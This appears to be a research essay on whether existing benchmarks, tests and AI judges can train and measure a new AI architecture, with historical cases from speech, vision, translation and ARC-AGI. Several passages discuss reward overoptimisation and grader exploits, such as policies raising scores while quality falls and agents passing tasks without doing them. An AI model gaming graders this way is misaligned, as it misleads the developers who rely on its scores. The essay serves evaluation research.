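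Giving partial credit for each inherited unit test that passes can reward a system for doing nothing, because many of those tests passed before it changed any code. If 18 of 20 tests already pass, an agent that does nothing scores 0.9, and one that fails at a repair and breaks a passing test scores less. Training could then teach the system to leave the code alone. Counting only the tests that failed at the start, and giving no credit if any of the others break, would remove that incentive.

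### Older, easier benchmarks as a ladder

Adding easier tasks worked where the other methods had failed. Prakash and Buvanesh used an equal mix of the ten-branch puzzle and a smaller one with five branches of five points each, and left the algorithm unchanged. The model learned the smaller puzzle and eventually solved the larger one too.

Other easy puzzles didn't help. With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two points, it could look the answer up in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average reward stalled at about 0.5, because the model had mastered only the easy half of the mixture. When Prakash and Buvanesh combined all four kinds of puzzle, the model learned them all. They advise including tasks of every available difficulty, because developers often can't tell in advance which ones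 will teach a transferable skill.

This result qualifies Verma's conclusion from the failed run that reinforcement learning can amplify successes but can't create them. That holds for a single task in isolation, but successes on a related task can raise the pass rate on the hard one above zero. The evidence comes from one small model and one puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or coding. As described earlier, Nano also got better results when its tasks were ordered from easy to hard. That test was more realistic but less demanding, because Nano could already do many of the tasks.

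A new architecture would have a partial ladder of this kind, because the field kept building harder benchmarks as models improved. In mathematics, it runs from the grade-school problems of GSM8K through the MATH collection to competition and olympiad problems. The untuned Nano scored 92% on GSM8K. Benchmarks that have become too easy for the best models could be useful again for a weaker system. A step of 128 groups contains about two informative ones for a strong model that passes each task 99.9% of the time, but 104 for a weaker model that passes 10% of the time. Reasoning Gym, which NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, can also generate tasks of adjustable difficulty.

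Existing tasks do not increase evenly in difficulty. In software, older benchmarks require writing a short function, while newer ones require a repair to a whole project, which also involves finding the right file, running commands and recovering from errors. A system could master the older benchmarks and still never pass the newer ones. There may also be few easier tasks left once developers set some aside for testing. The formal verification project had only 919 training tasks in its hard set, and not all of those produced informative groups.

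A system might fill the gaps by writing its own practice tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh cite work in which language models generate both subtasks and the programs that check them. But these programs, unlike the rules of Go, may be wrong, and a weak model is likely to write poor ones.

### Existing models as demonstrators

Existing models can write worked examples at any level of difficulty, and far more of them than people could. Even a few hundred are useful for checking that the training software works. In one of Verma's runs, 313 steps of fine-tuning raised the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly from 75.4% to 93.3%. Verma warns that this share can be high even when the model writes nonsense on its own, so developers should check the text it generates before starting reinforcement learning.

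In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei recommends imitation at first, to get a model's pass rate above zero. After that, Wei thinks a model should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of whoever it was imitating. That advice seems especially relevant to a new architecture, which might be good at something its transformer teachers do badly.

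Training can fail even with help from a capable model. Prakash and Buvanesh used helper models to complete their policy's unfinished attempts at the ten-branch puzzle, and scored each step by whether it improved the helper's chances of success. The helpers solved the puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time, and about 50% and 60% of steps got a non-zero score. The policy still learned nothing useful and often repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helper and policy behaved too differently, even though all their experiments used the same base model.

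*VH-GPO* (2026) tries to reduce the mismatch by starting from the student's own mistakes. When every attempt at a task fails, the software restores a saved state from one of them and lets a teacher model recover from there. It then tests the student from successive points along the recovery, and keeps only the teacher's actions up to the earliest point from which the student can finish alone. For the leap-year bug, the teacher might find the right file and leave the repair to the student. The method needs an environment whose state can be saved and restored, and a teacher and student that can act in it in the same way. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists further remedies, such as using the correct answer to revise a failed one.

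A very different learner might not be able to use demonstrations in their current form. A system that had never learned a language couldn't use Nano's 18 million samples. A system that controlled a mouse directly couldn't copy typed commands without some translation, though Universe recorded human players through the same screen, keyboard and mouse that its agents used. A system that didn't reason in words could imitate a transformer's actions and answers but not its written reasoning.

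Some researchers would rather avoid demonstrations. Patel put their case to Karpathy, saying that animals make sense of the world without labelled examples, so an AI system could perhaps learn from raw experience too. Karpathy replied that evolution gives animals a great deal before they are born, and described pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. They disagree partly about whether a better learning algorithm could make up for missing knowledge. AlphaZero's results settle that question only for games with fixed rules.

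A system of this kind, such as Oak Lab's planned agents or the brain-like AI that the researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts, would need another way to achieve its first successes. It might explore because it has a built-in preference for novelty, or practise in environments much simpler than any office or software project. If it learned by predicting what it observed, it could still learn what commands do from recordings of other models at work, without copying them.

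## Can inherited tests and graders take a system past the current frontier?

Once a new system can pass some tasks, inherited tools can take it a long way towards matching today's best models, because the tools cover much of what those models learned to do. To overtake them, it needs tasks they still fail and a scoring method that gives higher scores to work better than theirs. Most existing tests target the weaknesses of earlier models, many of which today's best models no longer have.

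### How much room do the tests leave?

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 2.0% before OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A system that solved every problem would now score only six points higher than the best current models, however much better it really was. Scores on coding tests are also nearing the maximum. Mehta and Chen's version of Nemotron 3.5 Super, which is far from the strongest model available, solved 92.1% of SWE-bench Pro V2.

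The evaluation group METR measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks in January 2026 would have taken a person eight hours or more. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. A laboratory that inherited only the January tasks could therefore have trouble telling a leading system from one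 well ahead of it. Harder tasks also need more human time. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours.

Tests of reliability leave more room for improvement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants. Even a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

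Developers can apply the same idea to older benchmarks by rewording the questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used a small OpenAI model to write the new versions and AI judges to check that the meaning had not changed. On a sample of 1,072 pairs, people agreed with the judges at least 96.9% of the time. The study then sorted questions into those a model answers correctly under every wording, under some and under none. Two models might both score 90% on 100 questions, even though one answers 90 correctly under every wording and ten under none, while the other answers 80 correctly under every wording and the remaining 20 half the time. A new system could overtake current models by being more dependable, which would be valuable in practice, but these tests can't show whether it can do anything current models can't.

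Inherited tests may also overrate a system whose weaknesses differ from those of current models. Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their exam concentrates on what current models find hard. A new architecture might interpret pictures well but forget names mentioned 50 pages earlier, a mistake current models rarely make. It could then beat current models on this exam and still be worse at office work. Older, easier benchmarks are useful for finding such weaknesses because they cover skills that developers of current models have stopped checking.

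Tests built on the weaknesses of current models don't stay difficult for long. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions about everyday situations, and its website now has the claim that ordinary people outperform every model tested struck out. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that the leading models still fail.

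Models can score well on benchmarks and still do much worse at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because the benchmarks and the company data cover different tasks, but they suggest that current models have plenty of room to improve at ordinary work, little of which the inherited tests cover.

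### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some of the gap between a system's benchmark score and 100% can come from wrong reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A system that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. To score 90%, a system would have to match about six of the wrong answers, either from memory or by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

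Flaws like these matter little to a system that scores 30%, because it can still learn from the many sound questions it gets wrong. They matter much more near the top of the scale, where defective questions may make up most of those a system still gets wrong. A laboratory that trained its system on those defective questions would reward it for reproducing errors.

Agent tasks have similar faults. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get a high score without doing the task. Thirteen of the updates changed only the estimate of how long a person would need. In total, METR removed or updated 40% of a suite it had built with care and used for its best-known results. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, suggest that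 METR's experience wasn't unusual.

### Why verifiers and judges have different limits

Checking work can be far easier than producing it, so a verifier can score work that its makers could not have done themselves. The Lean proof checker applies the same fixed rules to each step of a proof, whether the problem is a school exercise or has been unsolved for a century, and its developers did not need to know how to prove the theorems it checks. Kelly and colleagues list formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem and a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among recent AI achievements.

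Measurements of speed have no fixed ceiling. If the best known program for a job takes 4 milliseconds and a new system writes one that takes 3, a timer will record the improvement, even if nobody understands how the program works. But once a system passes all its unit tests, it learns nothing more from them.

Verifiers can still mislead. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A timer measures speed only on the chosen inputs. Many kinds of work also have no verifier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that developers can easily check answers in those fields and have deliberately targeted them. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. A new architecture trained with the same tools would probably also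 overtake current models in programming and mathematics first.

An AI grader can't reliably reward improvements it doesn't recognise. Suppose a new system writes a legal analysis that corrects a common misreading of a statute. A grader that has learned the misreading may mark the correction as a mistake and prefer an analysis that repeats the error. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that judges need to become stronger as models' answers become more sophisticated.

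### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. In the simplest case, a judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions and then uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Models A and B both get the same 80 right, but A also gets another 10 right and B another 15.

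Suppose an AI judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and scores other models by how often their answers match its own. Models A and B both get those 80 right. Model A repeats 10 of the judge's 20 mistakes and gets the other 10 questions right, so the judge gives it 90, which is also its true score. Model B repeats only five of the mistakes, so the judge gives it 85, although its true score is 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses in this way when every model gets right everything that the judge does. Real models don't fully meet that condition. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a broad knowledge test called MMLU, judged ten of the best models on that test, their order changed greatly but did not fully reverse.

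A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. If a judge agrees with the true verdict on a share r of answers, its score for a model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, developers can therefore trust its ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than:

2 × (1 − r)

At 85% agreement, the two models would need to be more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and separating models two points apart would require more than 99% agreement. This is a worst case, and most judges will do better, but developers can't tell how much better from the agreement rate alone.

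### Correcting the judge with human labels

Developers can correct a judge's estimate by having experts check a small sample. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers from a new system. Experts then label another 200 answers and accept 88% of them, while the judge accepts 82% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate was six points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the system is 86%.

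This method removes the bias, but the estimate is only as precise as the correction. Dorner and colleagues show that the best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of free verdicts from the judge, the number of expert labels needed falls to:

n × (1 − ρ²)

Under a known theorem, if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can use the judge to reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by more than half.

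The table applies the formula to a model that is right 90% of the time, assuming the judge rejects every wrong answer and some right ones.

| Judge's verdicts that are correct | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 741 |
| 90% | 556 |
| 95% | 370 |
| 97% | 256 |
| 99% | 101 |

In experiments on MMLU and the chat test MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges rarely cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. A new architecture that is still catching up would be one of the weaker models, so AI judges could replace a large share of the expert labels needed to measure its progress. They would be much less useful once it caught up, when its developers would most want to know how good it was.

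The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, though a slightly weaker version covers judges that score on a continuous scale. It also assumes that experts label a random sample correctly. It concerns how precisely developers can measure an average score, so it doesn't rule out using a weaker judge to train a stronger model. Training can work with a noisy signal if the better answers score higher often enough.

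Some later methods try to improve estimates by accounting for the judge's mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. In a simple version, if a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 81% of a system's answers overall, the system must be right 85% of the time. This works only if the error rates apply to the system being tested. If the judge accepted half of a new architecture's wrong answers because they looked unfamiliar, the same 81% would mean the system was right 77.5% of the time. The laboratory would need expert labels on its own system's answers to detect the difference.

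Using several judges also helps. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the error in an AI-judged benchmark into parts. One part comes from a judge's bias for or against a particular system, and adding questions never reduces it. On three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions ranked systems more reliably than one judge could with any number of questions. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30. An unfamiliar architecture would be especially exposed to this kind of error, so its developers should probably add another judge before adding more questions. But adding judges won't correct an error that all of them share.

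### When the score rises and quality falls

A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the grader rewards. At first this usually improves the policy's work. If training continues, the policy may start to exploit the grader's mistakes, so that its score keeps rising while the quality of its work falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

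Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. True quality followed one curve when they picked the best of many answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

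best of many: R = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

R is the gain in true quality, and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance). The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1 in the first formula, the gain is 0.8 when d is 2, peaks at 0.9 when d is 3, falls back to 0.8 when d is 4, and reaches zero when d is 6. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout.

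Larger reward models and more training labels produced higher peaks in policy performance. A fixed grader can therefore improve a policy only up to a limit, and a better grader raises that limit. A laboratory can't detect the peak from the grader's own scores, so it needs a separate check, such as a verifier or a regular sample of human ratings.

NVIDIA still had this problem with its chat graders in 2026. METR's corrections show that rule-based scoring also has exploitable flaws. A verifier may apply its rule perfectly even if the rule omits part of what its makers wanted.

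### Would a new architecture find new flaws?

A system with a new architecture would probably find flaws in inherited environments that developers have not repaired, because it may try things that earlier models did not. Developers repair the flaws they notice, usually after a model has exploited them. After years of use, an environment is therefore best protected against the behavior of the models trained in it. An agent that can make thousands of quick attempts, for instance, might come across a fault in the scoring software that slower agents never reached. A diffusion language model might produce odd texts that are unlike any the grader has been given and that it scores too highly.

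On the other hand, repairing a flaw in a tool repairs it for every system that uses the tool. If NVIDIA deletes a project's later history from an environment, no system can copy the correct patch from it, whatever its architecture. Developers of a new architecture would therefore get the repairs along with the tasks, which would put them in a better position than the first people to use those tasks. The new system would also begin with fewer abilities than the best current models, so it might at first be unable to use some exploits that take considerable skill.

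Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a system's skill affects exploitation. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimise more. NVIDIA saw more exploitation as its models grew. NVIDIA's evidence is more relevant to a system near the frontier because its models were far larger and more capable, but it did not run a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of size. To test the effect of architecture directly, a laboratory could use the same tools to train two systems of equal ability but different architectures, then compare the exploits they find. Until someone does this, a laboratory should read a sample of its system's highest-scoring attempts, where exploits tend to be most common.

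### Can the graders improve too?

The limits of today's graders would matter less if developers could improve them along with the system. The best evidence for this is about retraining graders. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, divided nine open models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judges by three methods on pairs of answers from the weaker group, one right and one wrong.

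All nine resulting judges did worse on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them than judges trained on the weaker group's answers. They were also still fairly good at judging the weaker models, scoring at most 3.3 points below judges trained to do that. So graders go out of date, but the loss was modest even though the stronger models solved about twice as many problems. Retraining made up for much of it.

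Singh and colleagues could label their training pairs because every problem had a known answer. For open-ended work beyond the abilities of current models, a laboratory would need experts to label the pairs, and they may also find the work hard to judge. All nine models were transformers, so the experiment shows the effect of greater ability but not of a different architecture.

A grader with tools can check things it couldn't work out by reading. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach their verdicts through explicit checks. For the leap-year repair in the first section, such a judge could run the patched program with 29 February 2027 as input and see whether it wrongly accepted the date. Each such check lets a verifier settle part of the judgement, and that part doesn't depend on the judge being smarter than the system.

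The reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence is weaker than for retraining. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that agents which improve themselves need fixed, rule-based checks as well as an AI judge. The paper did not evaluate the judge it proposes, and its other results come from single runs with one family of models. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in its tests, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the rest. Tools also help least with questions that no checkable fact can settle, such as whether a research plan is promising.

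A laboratory could instead build the grader from the new system itself, so that the grader improves whenever the system does. NVIDIA did something similar when it built Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat grader from Ultra, which suggests the method is practical for a hybrid model. But if the system's verdicts are right no more often than its answers, Dorner and colleagues' limit applies, and the laboratory still needs at least half the expert labels it would need without the grader to measure its progress. Self-grading therefore works best for tasks where checking is easier than answering. The system may also repeat its misconceptions when it grades, and the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured would make comparisons with other models unreliable.

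Current models are still poor at some kinds of test design and grading. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A new system that only matched these models would probably need human help to write harder tests for itself and to judge open-ended work.

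A narrower kind of test may not need an examiner stronger than the models it tests. In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a weaker reference model certifies the questions that stronger models will face. The small open model Qwen3-14B certified 51 of 107 valid questions. The test had few questions above Qwen3-14B's own level, and they covered a limited range of difficulty, but that range was wide enough that the test could challenge frontier models.

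## Did inherited tests speed up earlier changes of method?

Between about 2009 and 2016, neural networks replaced older statistical systems in speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation. Each time, researchers compared the two on tests that already existed. The tests made large gains easy to see, and in speech the old systems also labelled the new ones' training data. But speech researchers had tried neural networks two decades earlier without displacing the older method, so having a test ready was not enough to bring about the change.

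### Speech: the old system labels the data

Most speech recognisers of the time combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a sequence of states, each a part of a speech sound, and a Gaussian mixture model measured how well each short slice of a recording fitted each state. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a many-layered neural network and kept the hidden Markov model.

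To learn, the network needed a correct state for every slice of sound. Human transcripts list the words but not when each sound begins and ends, so the groups used a step called forced alignment:

1. An existing recogniser takes a recording and its transcript.
2. It works out the sequence of states that the words should produce.
3. It finds the most probable way to divide the recording among those states, in that order.
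4. The network learns to predict the state of each slice from the sound in and around it.

For a recording of "cat" cut into 30 slices, the old system might assign the first 8 to "c", the next 14 to "a" and the last 8 to "t". Real systems divide each sound further. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) calls this the standard approach.

The network also had to fit into the old system. It gave the probability of a state given the sound, while the hidden Markov model needed the reverse. Dividing by how common each state was in the aligned data solved this, apart from a factor that was the same for every state:

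P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

Deep networks had their first successes in speech recognition in 2009 on TIMIT, a set of recordings small enough for researchers to try many versions of a new method. Many older methods already had scores on it. An early deep network had an error rate of 22.4% in recognising individual sounds, compared with 24.4% for an earlier combination of classifiers. The old method was still improving, and one version reached 21.7%.

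The larger Switchboard test, made up of telephone conversations, gave a clearer result. With the same 309 hours of training data as the old method, the network cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. The old method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. By 2012 the groups had good results on five large tasks, about three years after the first success on TIMIT.

In experiments on voice search, the final network was more accurate when the system that did the alignment was more accurate. On Switchboard, updating the alignment reduced the error rate from 19.6% to 18.6%. This is a close precedent for using transformers to teach a new architecture, but the old recognisers had an easier task than many AI graders. People had supplied the right words, so the recogniser only had to decide when each sound occurred, which helps to explain how the network could surpass its teacher. A grader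 of open-ended answers has no such transcript to prevent it from rewarding the wrong thing.

The earlier attempts used networks with a single hidden layer. Hinton and colleagues write that the advantage of these networks was too small to challenge the established method, and that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time were adequate for training deeper networks on large amounts of data.

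### Vision: a new test as well as a new method

The ImageNet contest began in 2010, two years before a neural network won it. Entrants trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that a system could name five categories for each test image and was marked correct if one of them matched the label. This avoided penalising a system for answering "apple" first when a picture labelled "strawberry" also showed an apple.

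*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists most of the winning error rates below. The 2011 figure comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019).

| Year | Winner | Error rate with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | System without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2011 | System without deep learning | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
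| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet, the only deep network in the 2012 contest, finished about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used networks of the same general kind, and by 2014 nearly all of them did. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task, and the winners did better than that three years after AlexNet.

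Deep networks had already won four other computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012, with far less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size explains the difference. The better-established PASCAL VOC contest had only 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. When ImageNet's creators first described their collection in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before recognising one well.

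The test that changed the field was therefore quite new, and it came with the large training set that deep networks needed. Similarly, the oldest and best-known benchmarks might not reveal a new architecture's strengths.

### Translation: counting shared words

Neural translation systems inherited the test sets of WMT, a yearly translation contest, and an automatic score called BLEU. The score compares a system's translation with a human one by counting the word sequences they share:

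BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also appear in the human translation, p₂ is the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to sequences of four. B reduces the score of translations that are too short.

Suppose the human translation is "The committee postponed the vote until Monday". A system that writes "The committee postponed the vote until Sunday" gets the day wrong, but its four shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, which give a score of 0.81. Another system writes "The members delayed voting until Monday", which is nearly right but scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the human translation. Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set, so one such sentence lowers the overall score without reducing it to zero.

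A method that rephrases more freely than its rivals can therefore get a lower score than it deserves. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) found that BLEU greatly underestimated a system built on hand-written rules compared with statistical systems, which put together phrases from human translations.

Neural systems did well despite this risk. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported a BLEU score of 34.8 out of 100 on WMT's English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a statistical baseline and 37.0 for the best system at the time. In 2016, among systems trained only on the contest's own data, human judges at WMT ranked the University of Edinburgh's neural systems first or joint first in most of the language directions the university entered. Google began moving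 its translation service to neural networks that autumn, about two years after the first competitive results.

Using BLEU for training was less successful. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise their system's English-to-French BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but people's average rating of the translations, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The inherited score was good enough to show that neural translation worked, but it was a poor measure of the last improvements.

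Researchers kept using WMT's test data after they moved on from the method that first won on it. *The Second Half* notes that the 2014 edition became the main benchmark for the transformer, which replaced the earlier neural translators.

### Small recurrent models on ARC-AGI

A more recent case shows how quickly researchers can use a shared test to check a claim about architecture. ARC-AGI is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a transformation, such as extending a line to the edge, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid.

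In June 2025, the Singapore laboratory Sapient Intelligence published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Its model, HRM, has only 27 million parameters and is loosely based on the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. HRM reportedly solved 41% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles, and the result drew millions of views online.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published its own tests about ten weeks later, on 15 August, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning its settings, the score stayed within about 5 points of HRM's. Letting the model revise its answer once added 13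 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

Most of HRM's ability also came from training on the test puzzles' example grids, though not on their answers. When trained without the 560 other puzzles in its training data, it still scored 31%. During training, HRM learns to connect each puzzle's label with a transformation. It doesn't read the puzzle's examples when solving it, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it has never seen.

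Other researchers soon simplified the design. In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with TRM, a single network of 7 million parameters. *Less is More* won that year's first prize for papers, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) traced a substantial part of TRM's score to altered copies of the puzzles and to majority voting among the resulting answers.

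*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) then compared the main designs in the same software, with matched data and scoring. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved in two attempts.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model without recurrence | not given | 33.5% | 1.7% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 4.2% |
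| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| URM, a later design | 7 million | 53.3% | 7.5% |
| Their new model | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |

They also found that separate slow and fast modules brought no consistent benefit over a shared one. Much of the difference between models came from how developers trained and stabilised the repeated computation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, November 2026) went further and kept a single internal state instead of TRM's two. Its model solved 50.0% and 8.3%, slightly above the published results for TRM.

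Small differences on ARC-AGI-2 mean little because the test has only 120 puzzles. TRM's published score was 7.8%, compared with 2.5% in the table, a difference of about six puzzles.

Equal scores can also reflect different abilities. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent model that learns each puzzle's rule from the examples it sees while solving the puzzle, as a language model would. The model scored only 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but it was not trained on the test puzzles' examples and cost $0.0007 per puzzle.

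This line of work improved quickly, but it hasn't yet produced a general assistant. The models in the table learn one family of puzzles at a time, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that language models could use them as tools for narrow problems.

### Donoho's case for shared tests

The statistician David Donoho thinks shared tests are a main reason AI has progressed so quickly. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that a field advances unusually fast when its researchers share data, code that anyone can rerun, and challenges with a numerical score. A researcher can then repeat a rival's experiment within minutes, change one part and see whether the score improves, so good ideas spread through the field almost as fast as people can try them.

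In this account, all three have to be present. Without a scored challenge, researchers have no common task to improve on. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, they can't compare results directly. Without shared code, as in the Netflix contest to predict film ratings, they learn who won but can't easily build on the winning method.

The ARC-AGI case fits this well. Sapient had released HRM's code, so ARC Prize could swap out its modules and rerun the test. The company behind BDH-CQ keeps the model's dimensions and update rules secret. Outside auditors confirmed the model's score, but the secrecy means other researchers can't run the same kind of experiment to learn which parts of the design matter. A company with a secret new architecture could inherit every public benchmark and still miss much of the benefit Donoho describes.

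Donoho also makes the bolder claim that deep learning itself was replaceable. Later work found that quite different designs could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012, and he suggests that one of them might have led to similar progress if it had won and attracted the same investment. If he is right, good tests help whichever promising method arrives first, and which method wins depends partly on luck.

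One of his own examples counts against giving tests too much credit. Since 1994, researchers have competed to predict the shapes of proteins in a contest called CASP, which he praises for following all three practices. Predictions improved gradually for most of that time, then sharply when machine learning researchers joined, including DeepMind with its enormous computing resources.

### Do established tests favour established methods?

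Dotan and Milli argue that no test is neutral between kinds of model. Suppose method A is better with 10,000 training examples and method B is better with a million. A contest with 10,000 examples will favour A, and researchers may then collect the data and build the hardware that A needs. In their view, ImageNet changed what the field measured as well as which method it preferred. Researchers came to judge methods by accuracy with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which deep networks do best.

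Today's benchmarks may favour transformers in the same way. A test that reports only accuracy doesn't measure whether a new architecture can learn from very few examples or run on cheap hardware. The architecture's developers could compare it with a transformer at several sizes and amounts of data, since it might be slightly worse at small scales but better at larger ones.

The way researchers prepare the data can also cause this bias. Speech researchers had long converted recordings into a compact set of nearly independent numbers because the old statistical models worked best with them. Deep networks didn't need this, and their error rate on TIMIT fell by 1.7 percentage points when researchers gave them a less processed version of the sound. Testing them only with the inherited preparation would therefore have underestimated the new method.

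Answer keys have similar hidden conventions. Maze-Hard, another test for small recurrent models, asks for the shortest path through a maze. Some mazes have several equally short paths, but the key contains only the one that a particular search program chose. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's software added rotated and flipped copies of the training mazes without recalculating which path the program would choose. TRM's accuracy fell from 84.6% without these copies to 11.7% with them. After the researchers corrected the paths, it reached 94.5%.

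Tuning can favour the new architecture instead. ARC Prize tested a transformer in place of HRM, but ran it in software designed for HRM, with untuned settings and less computation. HRM's small lead may therefore overstate the value of its architecture.

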